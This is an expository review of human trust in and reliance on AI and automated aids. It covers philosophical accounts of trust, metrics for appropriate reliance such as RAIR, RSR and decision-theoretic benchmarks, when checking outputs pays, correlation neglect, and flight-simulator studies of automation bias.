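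A user's disposition to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and experience gradually becomes more important. But learned trust takes time to fall after faults and to recover, a pattern researchers have fitted with a first-order differential equation. The simplest such equation is d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*)/*τ*, where *T* is trust, *C* is capability on the same scale, and a larger *τ* means slower adjustment. Suppose an update cuts a model's accuracy from 95% to 65%, and the gap between the accuracy a user expects, initially 95%, and the new accuracy halves every ten uses. She still expects 80% after ten uses and about 73% after twenty.

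That sketch assumes that she sees the faults. If she cannot check the answers, her trust follows the accuracy she perceives, which may not have changed. Trust also changes less regularly than the equation implies. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large constant error, and that people will rely on a machine with a fault they know about, presumably because they can work around it. Distrust can sustain itself, since someone who has switched a system off may never see it improve.

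### Baier and Nguyen on trusting objects

Many philosophers would object that trust in automation is not really trust, because it cannot be betrayed, which is Annette Baier's test. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the test with a lecturer who uses a colleague's daily walk past her door at five to twelve as her signal to go and teach. If he stays at home one day, she is late, but he has not betrayed her, as he would have if he had promised to knock and didn't.

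Baier explained the difference by goodwill, which the lecturer attributes to the colleague when she trusts him. Later philosophers mostly dropped goodwill, partly because Onora O'Neill observed that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Karen Jones holds that a trustworthy person treats the fact that others count on her as a reason to act. Katherine Hawley holds that to trust someone is to believe he has made a commitment and to rely on him to keep it. All these accounts attribute to the trusted party a state that route planners do not have. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust in a planner would be unwarranted because it is not plausible, meaning that the conditions for trust do not exist.

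Nguyen accepts that people trust one another in this way but argues that there is another form of trust, which they can direct at objects. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. This involves a disposition to accept that the thing will work and a further disposition to turn aside questions about whether it will. A novice climber halfway up a wall relies completely on her rope but doesn't trust it in this sense, because she worries about it the whole time. An experienced climber who relies on the rope just as much does trust it, because he has stopped thinking about it.

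Nguyen also claims that objects can pass Baier's test. People speak of the ground betraying them in an earthquake, or of their memory betraying them as it fails. A collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, but failing steering provokes something sharper, because the driver had made the car part of how she acts. (This resembles extended cognition, though Nguyen's argument does not need tools to be literally part of anyone's mind.)

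A defender of Baier can say that talk of trusting objects is metaphorical, or, with Sanford Goldberg, that anger at an object that fails is meant for its manufacturer. Nguyen answers that the manufacturer's goodwill is irrelevant to a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope, because she needs to know what that particular rope has been through. And if the talk is metaphorical, we still need to explain why people use that metaphor. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also allows trust in objects and surroundings, but as a stance that comes before anyone can form justified beliefs. That account fits trust in the ground underfoot better than trust in a recently installed program.

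Nguyen's distinction between relying on something while checking it and relying on it without question is useful whoever is right about the word "trust". It applies to people, like the students mentioned earlier, who say they distrust AI but rely on it heavily. Nguyen imagines a psychologist who studies how unreliable memory is but still trusts each of her own memories, such as what she ate for breakfast, without question. A student could likewise believe that chatbots make things up and still copy down today's answer without checking it.

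Nguyen's account conflicts with that of Lee and See, who want trust that can follow changes in capability from moment to moment. Nguyen's trust is meant to resist everyday doubts, because settling the question frees a person's attention for other things, and someone who reconsiders her trust at every output saves no attention. His account does allow a compromise, since people usually trust a thing only for particular functions. The user with 700 cases could leave the 500 easy ones unquestioned and examine the other 200, but only if she has a way to tell which are which.

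### What "trustworthy AI" could mean

If Baier's side of the dispute is right, a program cannot be trustworthy, just as it cannot be loyal, so "trustworthy AI" must either mean reliable AI or refer to the people behind it. Hawley extends her account to groups and organisations, which allows a company to be trustworthy even if its product cannot be. This usefully keeps attention on the company, which can make promises and be held to them.

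On Nguyen's account, a system could itself be trustworthy if it were fit for people to use without question for a specific function. Good average accuracy would not be enough, especially when the provider can change the system without users seeing it. Nguyen describes Google Search as an assembly of constantly revisable modules from thousands of sources, and calls people technologically gullible if they build each new device into their lives without considering such changes. Nguyen also points out that some makers no longer understand what they have made. If so, an honest company can unknowingly release an untrustworthy system. A defender of Baier's view can reply that an honest company would not invite people to rely on something it had no good grounds to vouch for.

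Economists tend to avoid the dispute. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, notes that Durán and Pozzi separate reliance, which may rest on observed regularities, from trust, which often involves expectations of benevolence and mutual obligation. He then uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. He also cites a condition from Jacovi and colleagues, that people's trust should be causally connected to the system's actual trustworthiness. This condition requires more than calibration. If a user believes a system is right 85% of the time because of an advertisement that happened to be accurate, her trust is calibrated, but she would have trusted the system just as much had it been useless.

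### Stated trust and actual reliance

Defining trust as a kind of reliance makes it hard to test how well trust predicts reliance. Studies that measure the two separately have found links of varying strength. Lee and See report an equation for changes over time that accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation in a simulated plant. The same analysis showed that trust and reliance have inertia, so the equation may have fit well partly because operators carried on as before. The link looks weaker in an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated aids.

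More recent evidence is limited. Fike and colleagues searched for experiments and surveys on trust in AI advice under risk or conflicting information and ended up with six, only two of which tested effects on reliance. In Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants' trust ratings fell further than their reliance did when the AI made errors. In Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), higher risk affected stated trust in the AI more than it affected actual use.

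People can lower their trust in a system and still be right to follow it. The gap between trust ratings and behaviour is therefore not necessarily a sign that people fail to recalibrate properly, though Fike and colleagues take it as one. Suppose a user expects a system to be right 90% of the time and herself 60%. If some errors lead her to lower the first figure to 75%, she should still follow the system. Relying on a single answer is close to a yes-or-no choice, so trust can fall a long way before behaviour changes. This may not justify the behaviour of Klingbeil's participants, whom Fike and colleagues describe as over-relying even after the errors. But showing that such a gap is a mistake requires figures for how well the system and the person would each have done.

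Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. Irlenbusch warns against inferring trust from use, and cites an experiment by Ackfeld and Güth in which people became more willing to share personal data when they had strategic reasons to and could compare themselves with peers. Similarly, an employee whose manager counts accepted suggestions will accept many of them whether or not she trusts the software.

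### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", a preference in some settings for an algorithm's judgement over a human's. Irlenbusch, who surveys experiments mainly from 2020 to 2026, concludes that neither tendency is general. People underuse helpful systems because of opacity, worries about their autonomy or distrust of institutions, but they also over-rely on poor systems, disclose too much to them, and delegate decisions to avoid responsibility. He treats the experiments as evidence of how these behaviours arise, not of how common they are outside the laboratory.

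Errors put Dietvorst's participants off but had a more modest effect on reliance among Klingbeil's. Expectations may explain some of this difference. Lee and See note that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when it makes mistakes. Self-confidence probably matters too. In a study of a car navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who could rely on their own knowledge of the streets, than among those in an unfamiliar one. These explanations are plausible, but they come from older studies of other systems.

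Whether people should stop using an algorithm after it makes an error depends on what replaces it. If the algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases and the person who replaces it is wrong in 20%, switching doubles the number of errors. People do not always compare the two accurately. Lee and See cite an experiment in which participants were more confident in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

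People sometimes refuse to rely on automation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Irlenbusch cites work by Hannon, Ciriello and Gal (2024) on resistance grounded in agency or dignity. A patient may know that a program reads scans better than her doctor and still want the doctor to decide. An experiment that scores only correct answers would classify her as under-relying, even though she judged the program's accuracy correctly.

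Aversion and appreciation are also averages over many decisions. The user with 700 cases rejects good advice on 500 of them and accepts advice at bad odds on the other 200, so she could appear averse in one experiment and appreciative in another, depending on which cases the researchers gave her.

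## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

The mistakes of the user with 700 cases are easy to identify because the example states how accurate she and the system were on each kind of case. Researchers rarely know that much about real users, and they disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed way to score it.

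### Outcome, discrimination and the best available policy

The simplest definition, based on outcomes, is that a user relies appropriately when she accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Ten of the 22 experiments used this definition, which is easy to apply if the researcher knows the right answers.

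The outcome definition counts errors as over-reliance even when nobody in the user's position could have detected them. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right on 95 of 100 scans, and a doctor would be right on 80 by herself. The aid's five wrong results look just like the other 95, and she has no other evidence about which they are. Accepting all 100 is the best she can do, yet this counts as five instances of over-reliance. The count is a fair measure of harm, since five patients got wrong results, but it is an unfair judgement on the doctor, who could have avoided those errors only by luck or by ignoring the aid and making 20 errors of her own.

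The definition can also be too generous, because a colleague who accepts all 100 results without looking at a scan scores as high as the careful doctor.

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed defining appropriate reliance as discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Someone who spots a mistake but accepts it because her manager dislikes overrides has only the first part of this ability. Neither doctor has either part, since neither can pick out the five errors. The definition describes both doctors accurately, but it is no guide to what the careful doctor should have done instead.

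The decision-theoretic definition compares a user's choices with the best policy available to someone with the same information. The careful doctor follows that policy, so she relies appropriately even though five results are wrong. If four of the five errors had occurred on visibly smudged scans, the best policy might have been to overrule the aid on those scans, in which case accepting every result would have been a mistake. This definition comes closest to the ordinary idea of relying on a system when it serves one's goals, because it separates bad judgement from bad luck. It is also the hardest to apply, because the researcher has to decide what the user could have known.

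### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure discrimination with two ratios. For example, a doctor might answer a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans, see a program's answer, and then give her final answer. Her first answer and the program's are both right on 60 scans, only hers is right on 10, only the program's is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. Alone, she would get 70 right and the program would get 80.

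On 20 of the scans, she was wrong and the advice was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of these on which she switches to the correct answer. If she switches on 15, her RAIR is 15/20 = 0.75. On another 10 scans, she was right and the advice was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of these on which she keeps her answer. If she keeps it on 6, her RSR is 6/10 = 0.60.

Assuming she never changes an answer the program agrees with, her final total is 60 + 15 + 6 = 81. For any other user facing these scans the total would be

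60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR.

Someone who discriminated perfectly between the program's right and wrong answers would get 90 scans right, because the person and the program were both wrong on the last 10. Someone who always ignores the program has an RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1 and gets 70 right, while someone who always follows it has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0 and gets 80 right.

If a user switches to the AI's advice at random on some share of the disagreements, her RAIR will on average equal that share and her RSR will equal the remainder, so the two scores will add up to 1. The doctor's scores add up to 1.35, which shows that she can partly tell good advice from bad. Still, she gets only one more scan right than if she had always followed the AI's advice.

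A change in only one of the ratios can be misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than those shown feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than those shown no explanation. The estimates were imprecise and the comparison groups differ, but the pattern suggests that examples made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with an overall score. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

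Both ratios leave out cases where the person's first answer agrees with the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain that such cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement. They used the ratios in an online study in which 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice, while the balanced one helped them do so over time.

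The results depend heavily on whether researchers count agreement. The table sorts the doctor's 100 scans by the labels that Raees and Papangelis collected. The last column uses a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence did good or harm. Two of the 22 experiments used this scheme.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scans | By outcome | By discrimination | By influence |
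|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
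| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |

The doctor followed wrong advice on 14 of 20 scans (70%) when measured by outcome, but on 4 of 10 (40%) when measured by discrimination. Both figures describe the same behaviour. The labels can also mislead readers who move between papers, since the 15 scans on which the program's advice corrected her mistake count as "over-reliance" in the last column, though of a beneficial sort.

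### Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic framework

The ratios measure how well the doctor discriminated, but not how well she could have done. To address this, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. Their framework then compares her results with the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. She may fall short because she follows the AI too often or too rarely, or because she follows it at the right rate but on the wrong occasions.

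The 100 scans can illustrate this if we suppose that some are visibly blurred. Of the 30 scans on which the doctor and the program disagree, 18 are sharp, and the program is right on 16 of those. The other 12 are blurred, and the program is right on only 4. A rational doctor who can see the blur and knows how it affects the program's accuracy follows the program on the sharp scans and her own judgment on the blurred ones. She gets 60 + 16 + 8 = 84 right.

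That is 6 short of perfect discrimination, because even this doctor cannot identify the 2 sharp scans on which the program is wrong or the 4 blurred ones on which it is right. The real doctor made 9 errors on the disagreements, and all of them would count against her under the outcome definition. By the decision-theoretic standard, she made only 3 more errors than she had to.

She followed the program on 19 of the 30 disagreements (15 rightly and 4 wrongly), whereas the best policy follows it on 18. The best way to follow it 19 times would be to choose all the sharp scans and one blurred one, which would give her about 83.7 right on average. Following the program too often therefore accounts for about 0.3 of the 3 scans by which she fell short of the best policy, and following it on the wrong scans accounts for the other 2.7. Like the user with 700 cases, she mainly needs to learn where the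 system fails.

The calculation depends heavily on what we assume she could know. If nobody ever told her which of her answers were right, she could not have learned that the program fails on blurred scans, and the fair benchmark falls to 80, the total for always following the program. She then did slightly better than could be expected. If a specialist could have spotted a further warning sign, the benchmark for a specialist would be higher than 84. Doctors will therefore look better by this standard when their hospital withholds error rates, because their ignorance is not their fault, but there is still a problem to fix.

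### When checking pays

The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to check an output. If a system is right with probability *p* and each error causes a loss *L*, a user who accepts every output loses an average of (1 − *p*)*L* per output.

Now add a checker who catches a share *d* of the errors and puts them right, but who also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. Each check costs *c*. The errors she misses cost (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*, and the new errors she introduces cost *pfL*. Subtracting these and the cost of the check from the original loss shows that checking pays when

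(1 − *p*)*dL* − *pfL* > *c*.

If she catches half the errors and overturns 2% of correct outputs, then *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the left side is 0.05*L* − 0.018*L* = 0.032*L*. For checking to be worthwhile, an error must lose her at least about 31 times as much as a check does, so a two-minute check is worthwhile if an error would waste more than about an hour.

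With a system that is right 99% of the time, the left side is 0.005*L* − 0.0198*L*, which is negative. In 1,000 outputs, she catches 5 of the 10 errors but spoils about 20 of the 990 correct outputs, so her checking makes the results worse even if it takes no time or effort. Checking stops improving the results when the system's accuracy *p* reaches the point where *p*/(1 − *p*) = *d*/*f*, which here is about 96%.

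Checking a very reliable system can still be worthwhile. The formula assumes that overturning a correct output does as much harm as missing an error, which is often false. If overturning a correct "healthy" result only leads to a second scan, it might do a tenth as much harm as missing a tumour. The left side at 99% accuracy is then 0.005*L* − 0.00198*L*, or about 0.003*L*, so checks that take little effort are worthwhile again.

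A failure signal also changes the result. Suppose the 99% system flags 50 of its 1,000 outputs, including 8 of its 10 errors. If the checker reviews only the flagged outputs, she catches 4 errors and spoils about one of the 42 correct outputs. This leaves about 3 fewer errors overall, whereas checking everything would have added 15.

The same formula applies to the doctor with 100 scans. She corrected 6 of the program's 20 errors, so *d* = 0.3, and overturned 5 of its 80 correct answers, so *f* = 0.0625. That gives 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, or one more correct scan than the program. Her *d* is only half her RSR because RSR leaves out the 10 scans where both were wrong and she could not have caught the error.

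In practice *d* and *f* can change. As a system improves, its users see fewer errors and may pay less attention, which would lower *d*. The formula also leaves out whether a person wants to make the decision herself.

### What experiments measure

Most experiments use cruder measures than these. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's. Eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. Some papers, including the one discussed below, calculate the switch fraction only over initial disagreements. A high agreement fraction doesn't necessarily show heavy reliance. The doctor's final answers match the program's on 89 of 100 scans, but they would have matched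 on 70 if she had never seen its advice.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves her estimate toward the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If she first guesses 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55, the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. Like the switch fraction, this measure does not show whether she was right to move.

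Measures that compare a person's answers before and after advice require the person to answer before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies used this order. Many people who use a chatbot see its answer before they have formed their own, so these studies may miss much of what goes wrong in ordinary use. Their participants were also mostly novices (in 20 studies), and seven studies used a simulated AI. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, likewise complain that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decisions.

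*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it studied experts. It applied a set of measures to more than 15,000 decisions by clinicians. The paper reports 330 clinicians, although its four groups add up to 314. Twelve radiologists judged knee MRI scans, 21 medical professionals judged heart traces, seven orthopaedists looked for fractures on X-rays, and 274 specialists and trainees watched short endoscopy videos. Each gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, and answered again. The AI was right between 70% and 80% of the time.

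Campagner and colleagues argue that researchers should measure influence, meaning the AI's power to change a person's mind or confidence. Their influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the AI and people's final answers, minus the same figure for their first answers. In the MRI study, the radiologists' final answers agreed with the AI's 71% of the time, but the index was zero, which means they would have agreed about as often without the AI. In the X-ray study, agreement was almost the same, at 72%, but the index was 0.27.

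They also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts cases where the user rightly switches to the AI's answer, rightly keeps her own, or reaches the right answer after both she and the AI were wrong. Cases where the two agree count if her confidence rises when the answer is right or falls when it is wrong.

The score includes the cases that RAIR and RSR leave out, but it can penalize users whose confidence stays the same. A radiologist who is already certain of a correct diagnosis cannot become more certain when the AI agrees, so the score treats her as if she had relied badly. If the doctor's confidence stayed the same on all 70 scans where she and the program agreed, she would score only 0.21, despite being right on 81. The "appropriate influence" measure built on this score has the same problem, since its model of chance assumes that confidence always rises or falls. That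 may partly explain why the MRI study's result was far below chance, at −0.59.

So it is hard to interpret the claim in *Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, that appropriate reliance among clinicians is well below 50%. Their pooled score is 0.28, using the same formula and the same groups of clinicians. The two papers also report different scores for the study of heart traces, 0.52 in one and 0.17 in the other. Until someone explains the gap, the absolute scores deserve little weight.

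The finding that clinicians listened too little to the AI is more secure because it rests on simple counts. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their first answer 72% of the time on average. In both papers, clinicians correctly resisted wrong advice more often than they were misled by it, and in the MRI study the radiologists rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted it. The X-ray study was an exception. The orthopaedists usually accepted correct advice, but there were only seven of them, judging 12 images each.

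Campagner and colleagues object that Guo's approach counts following good advice but not rejecting bad advice. This would be a fair criticism of the rate of reliance alone, since the doctor could follow the program on 18 disagreements and choose the wrong 18. But Guo and colleagues measure the loss from poor discrimination separately, and following bad advice increases that loss.

### Correlation neglect

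Another problem with rewarding people for growing more confident when an AI agrees with them is that agreement sometimes adds no evidence. A radiologist might start with even odds that a lump is malignant. A bright spot on the scan favours cancer by 4 to 1, and the patient's history favours a harmless lump by 6 to 1. Together these make a harmless lump more likely, by 6 to 4. A program that uses only the same spot then reports odds of 4 to 1 for cancer. This matches her own reading of the spot, so it adds no evidence. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies by 4 again, arrives at 16 to 6 in favour of cancer, and wrongly abandons her sound judgement that the lump is probably harmless.

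Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of how people use AI. The model splits the effect of AI advice into the value of what it adds to the person's own information and a penalty for using it badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. Someone who reasons perfectly never loses by getting more information, because she can ignore it. A better benchmark score shows that a system knows more, but that may be of little use to someone who already knew the same things.

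*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model. The person and the AI each have a set of cues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each side's cues add up to a log-odds value, ℓ<sub>H</sub> for the person and ℓ<sub>A</sub> for the AI. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of ℓ<sub>H</sub> + *β*ℓ<sub>A</sub>, where *β* is her trust in the AI and *β* = 1 means that she gives its evidence full weight.

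Let *τ* stand for the strength of each side's evidence. Either side working alone is right with probability Φ(√(*τ*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *β* = 1, the person who ignores the overlap is right with probability Φ(*r*), where

*r* = (*τ*<sub>H</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub>) / √(2(*τ*<sub>H</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub> + 2*λτ*<sub>A</sub>)).

The last term under the root accounts for the accuracy lost when the person counts shared evidence twice. If *τ*<sub>H</sub> = 1, *τ*<sub>A</sub> = 0.4 and *λ* = 0.9, the person alone is right 76.0% of the time and the AI 67.3%. If she uses the AI's advice without allowing for the overlap, her accuracy falls to 75.2%. If she allows for it, her accuracy rises to 76.1%.

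At this level of overlap and trust, the AI's advice makes her perform worse if its evidence is less than 0.8 times as strong as hers. Between 0.8 and about 1.07 times, the two do best together, and above that the AI does better alone. Less overlap widens the range in which working together is best, and with an overlap of half or less, the advice never makes her perform worse than she would alone. Lower trust also protects her from weak and redundant advice, but it lowers the relative strength of evidence at which the AI alone outperforms the pair. A person who neglects overlap can therefore sometimes do better by also trusting the AI too little.

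The theory predicts only modest harm from double-counting. At a trust of 1, double-counting can lower a person's accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. Overtrust can increase this loss.

The data also show little correlation neglect. Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and the data ruled out workers ignoring it completely. Their main failing was apparently trusting the AI too little, as they gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight that the model recommends (*β* = 0.285). At that level of trust, the advice could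 hurt a worker who ignored overlap altogether only if the overlap exceeded 0.86.

Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by running each model up to 50 times on a question and counting how often it was right. The workers saw only one answer, not the count. Some of the apparent distrust in the trust figure may therefore be ignorance of how reliable the AI was on that question, which is not the workers' error by Guo's standard.

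Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question to choose between their two answers. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI on about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who, unlike the rule, could read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

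The experiment therefore supports the claim that overlap matters less than the theory allows, at least for quiz questions and two older models. A radiologist and a program looking at the same scan probably share much more evidence. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), an MIT News article, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. RAIR and RSR would not count her error, because they exclude cases of initial agreement.

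### Whether people and AI do better together

Pessimists about human–AI teams usually cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found that, on average across many tasks and systems, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This is a demanding comparison. If the doctor with 100 scans had got 78 right with the program's help, she would have failed it because the program alone gets 80, even though she would have made 8 fewer errors than she would have without it.

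Later results partly fit the same pattern. In ChatBench, workers using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while the model alone scored 88.4%. With Llama, the pair scored 79.5% and the model alone 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better. All these workers would have scored much lower without help, so whether the teams succeeded depends on whether they are compared with a person alone or an AI alone.

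Cabitza and colleagues found more encouraging results. Clinicians' accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points (2 in the paper's summary) after they saw the AI's advice. It rose even in the X-ray study and one of the endoscopy studies, where the AI was less accurate than the average clinician, so in those studies clinicians with advice did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. But all the clinicians got a second look at the case, and some might have corrected themselves without advice. A control group that answered twice without advice would have settled this.

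As an AI becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a person reviewing its outputs to be more accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person corrects half of its errors, she can overturn up to about 5.6% of its correct outputs before her decisions become less accurate than the AI's. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to 0.5%.

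## Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A person who reviews a system's outputs can correct only the errors she looks for, and already having an answer gives her less reason to look. The bias differs from over-reliance because either can occur without the other. A radiologist who accepts a correct result without opening the scan shows automation bias but makes no mistake. If she studies the scan carefully and then wrongly agrees with the program, she over-relies on it without showing the bias. Experimenters can rarely observe how people search for and weigh evidence, so they mostly count the errors that the bias should produce.

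A person makes a commission error when she follows a wrong directive or warning from an automated system, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. An example is reporting a harmless shadow as a tumour because a program marked it. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a tumour that the program left unmarked.

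### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) was the first study to directly compare cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The participants were 80 undergraduates earning course credit. Each flew eight short flights on a simplified simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the map and the gauges.

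The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could miss events or give faulty directives, and that their other instruments were always accurate. Skitka describes these instructions in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this and four other experiments. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
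|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong directives. Only one student followed none of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. (The 3% does not mean that the unaided students responded correctly to the rest, because on these events the experimenters counted any button press as noticing.)

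In the 1999 study, students with the automated aid did better over all 100 events than students without it, by about five events. The abstract's statement that participants without automation did better is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the full set. The students were novices with ten minutes of practice, so these percentages don't establish error rates for flight crews.

Professional pilots make such errors too. Aviation Today describes trials by the same research group in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The engine alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was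 not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a possible reason for this mismatch in a simulator study of pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but which had not been present. A pilot who believes he saw a second sign of fire will sincerely report that he checked. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether they verify a system's outputs.

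The false fire alarm test had no comparison group of pilots without the alert system, so it cannot show how much of the error came from automation. In a separate study cited by Aviation Today, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

### Why people follow a machine's cue

One explanation is that people are saving effort. Reading one message is easier than scanning five instruments, and the message is usually right. The student experiment only partly supports this. Students with the aid did no better at joystick tracking than students without it, so if the aid saved them any effort, they did not obviously put it into tracking. Both groups also rated the task as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard.

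Another explanation is that people treat the machine as an authority. On this account, they think that computers are smarter than they are and conform as they might to a senior colleague. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss one account based on too much trust and another based on mental shortcuts. The students' estimates count against a simple version of the trust account. On average, they thought that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underrated its directives by about as much. They still followed it, although they knew that the gauges beside it were more reliable.

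Still, students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate committed more omission errors (correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.6). They reported this belief after the flights, so it may have led them to follow the aid, or following the aid may have led to the belief.

A third possibility is that people feel less responsible when they share a task with an aid. People pull less hard on a rope, clap less loudly and think of fewer ideas in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the events also made more errors, with correlations of similar size.

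In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 crews of two. Both crew members were responsible for monitoring, but the crews made about as many errors of each kind as the individuals did. Crew members may have left some of the checking to each other, but the co-pilots were also busy with a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which may explain the result just as well.

Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in Mosier and colleagues' study. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

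One explanation for automation bias is anchoring, which is not specific to machines. People estimating a number tend to start from the first number they see and adjust too little, even when that number is irrelevant. If a program displays "40%" before a pathologist looks at the slide, her estimate may shift towards 40% whether or not she trusts the program.

These explanations do not establish whether a pilot who shuts down the wrong engine failed to look at the gauges, or looked at them but gave the computer's message more weight. To separate these possibilities, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. The scenario stated how reliable each source was, and the students chose which engine to turn off. They mostly followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges)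 to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, so the students as a group did not favour the computer when shown both sources, although some leaned towards it and others towards the gauges.

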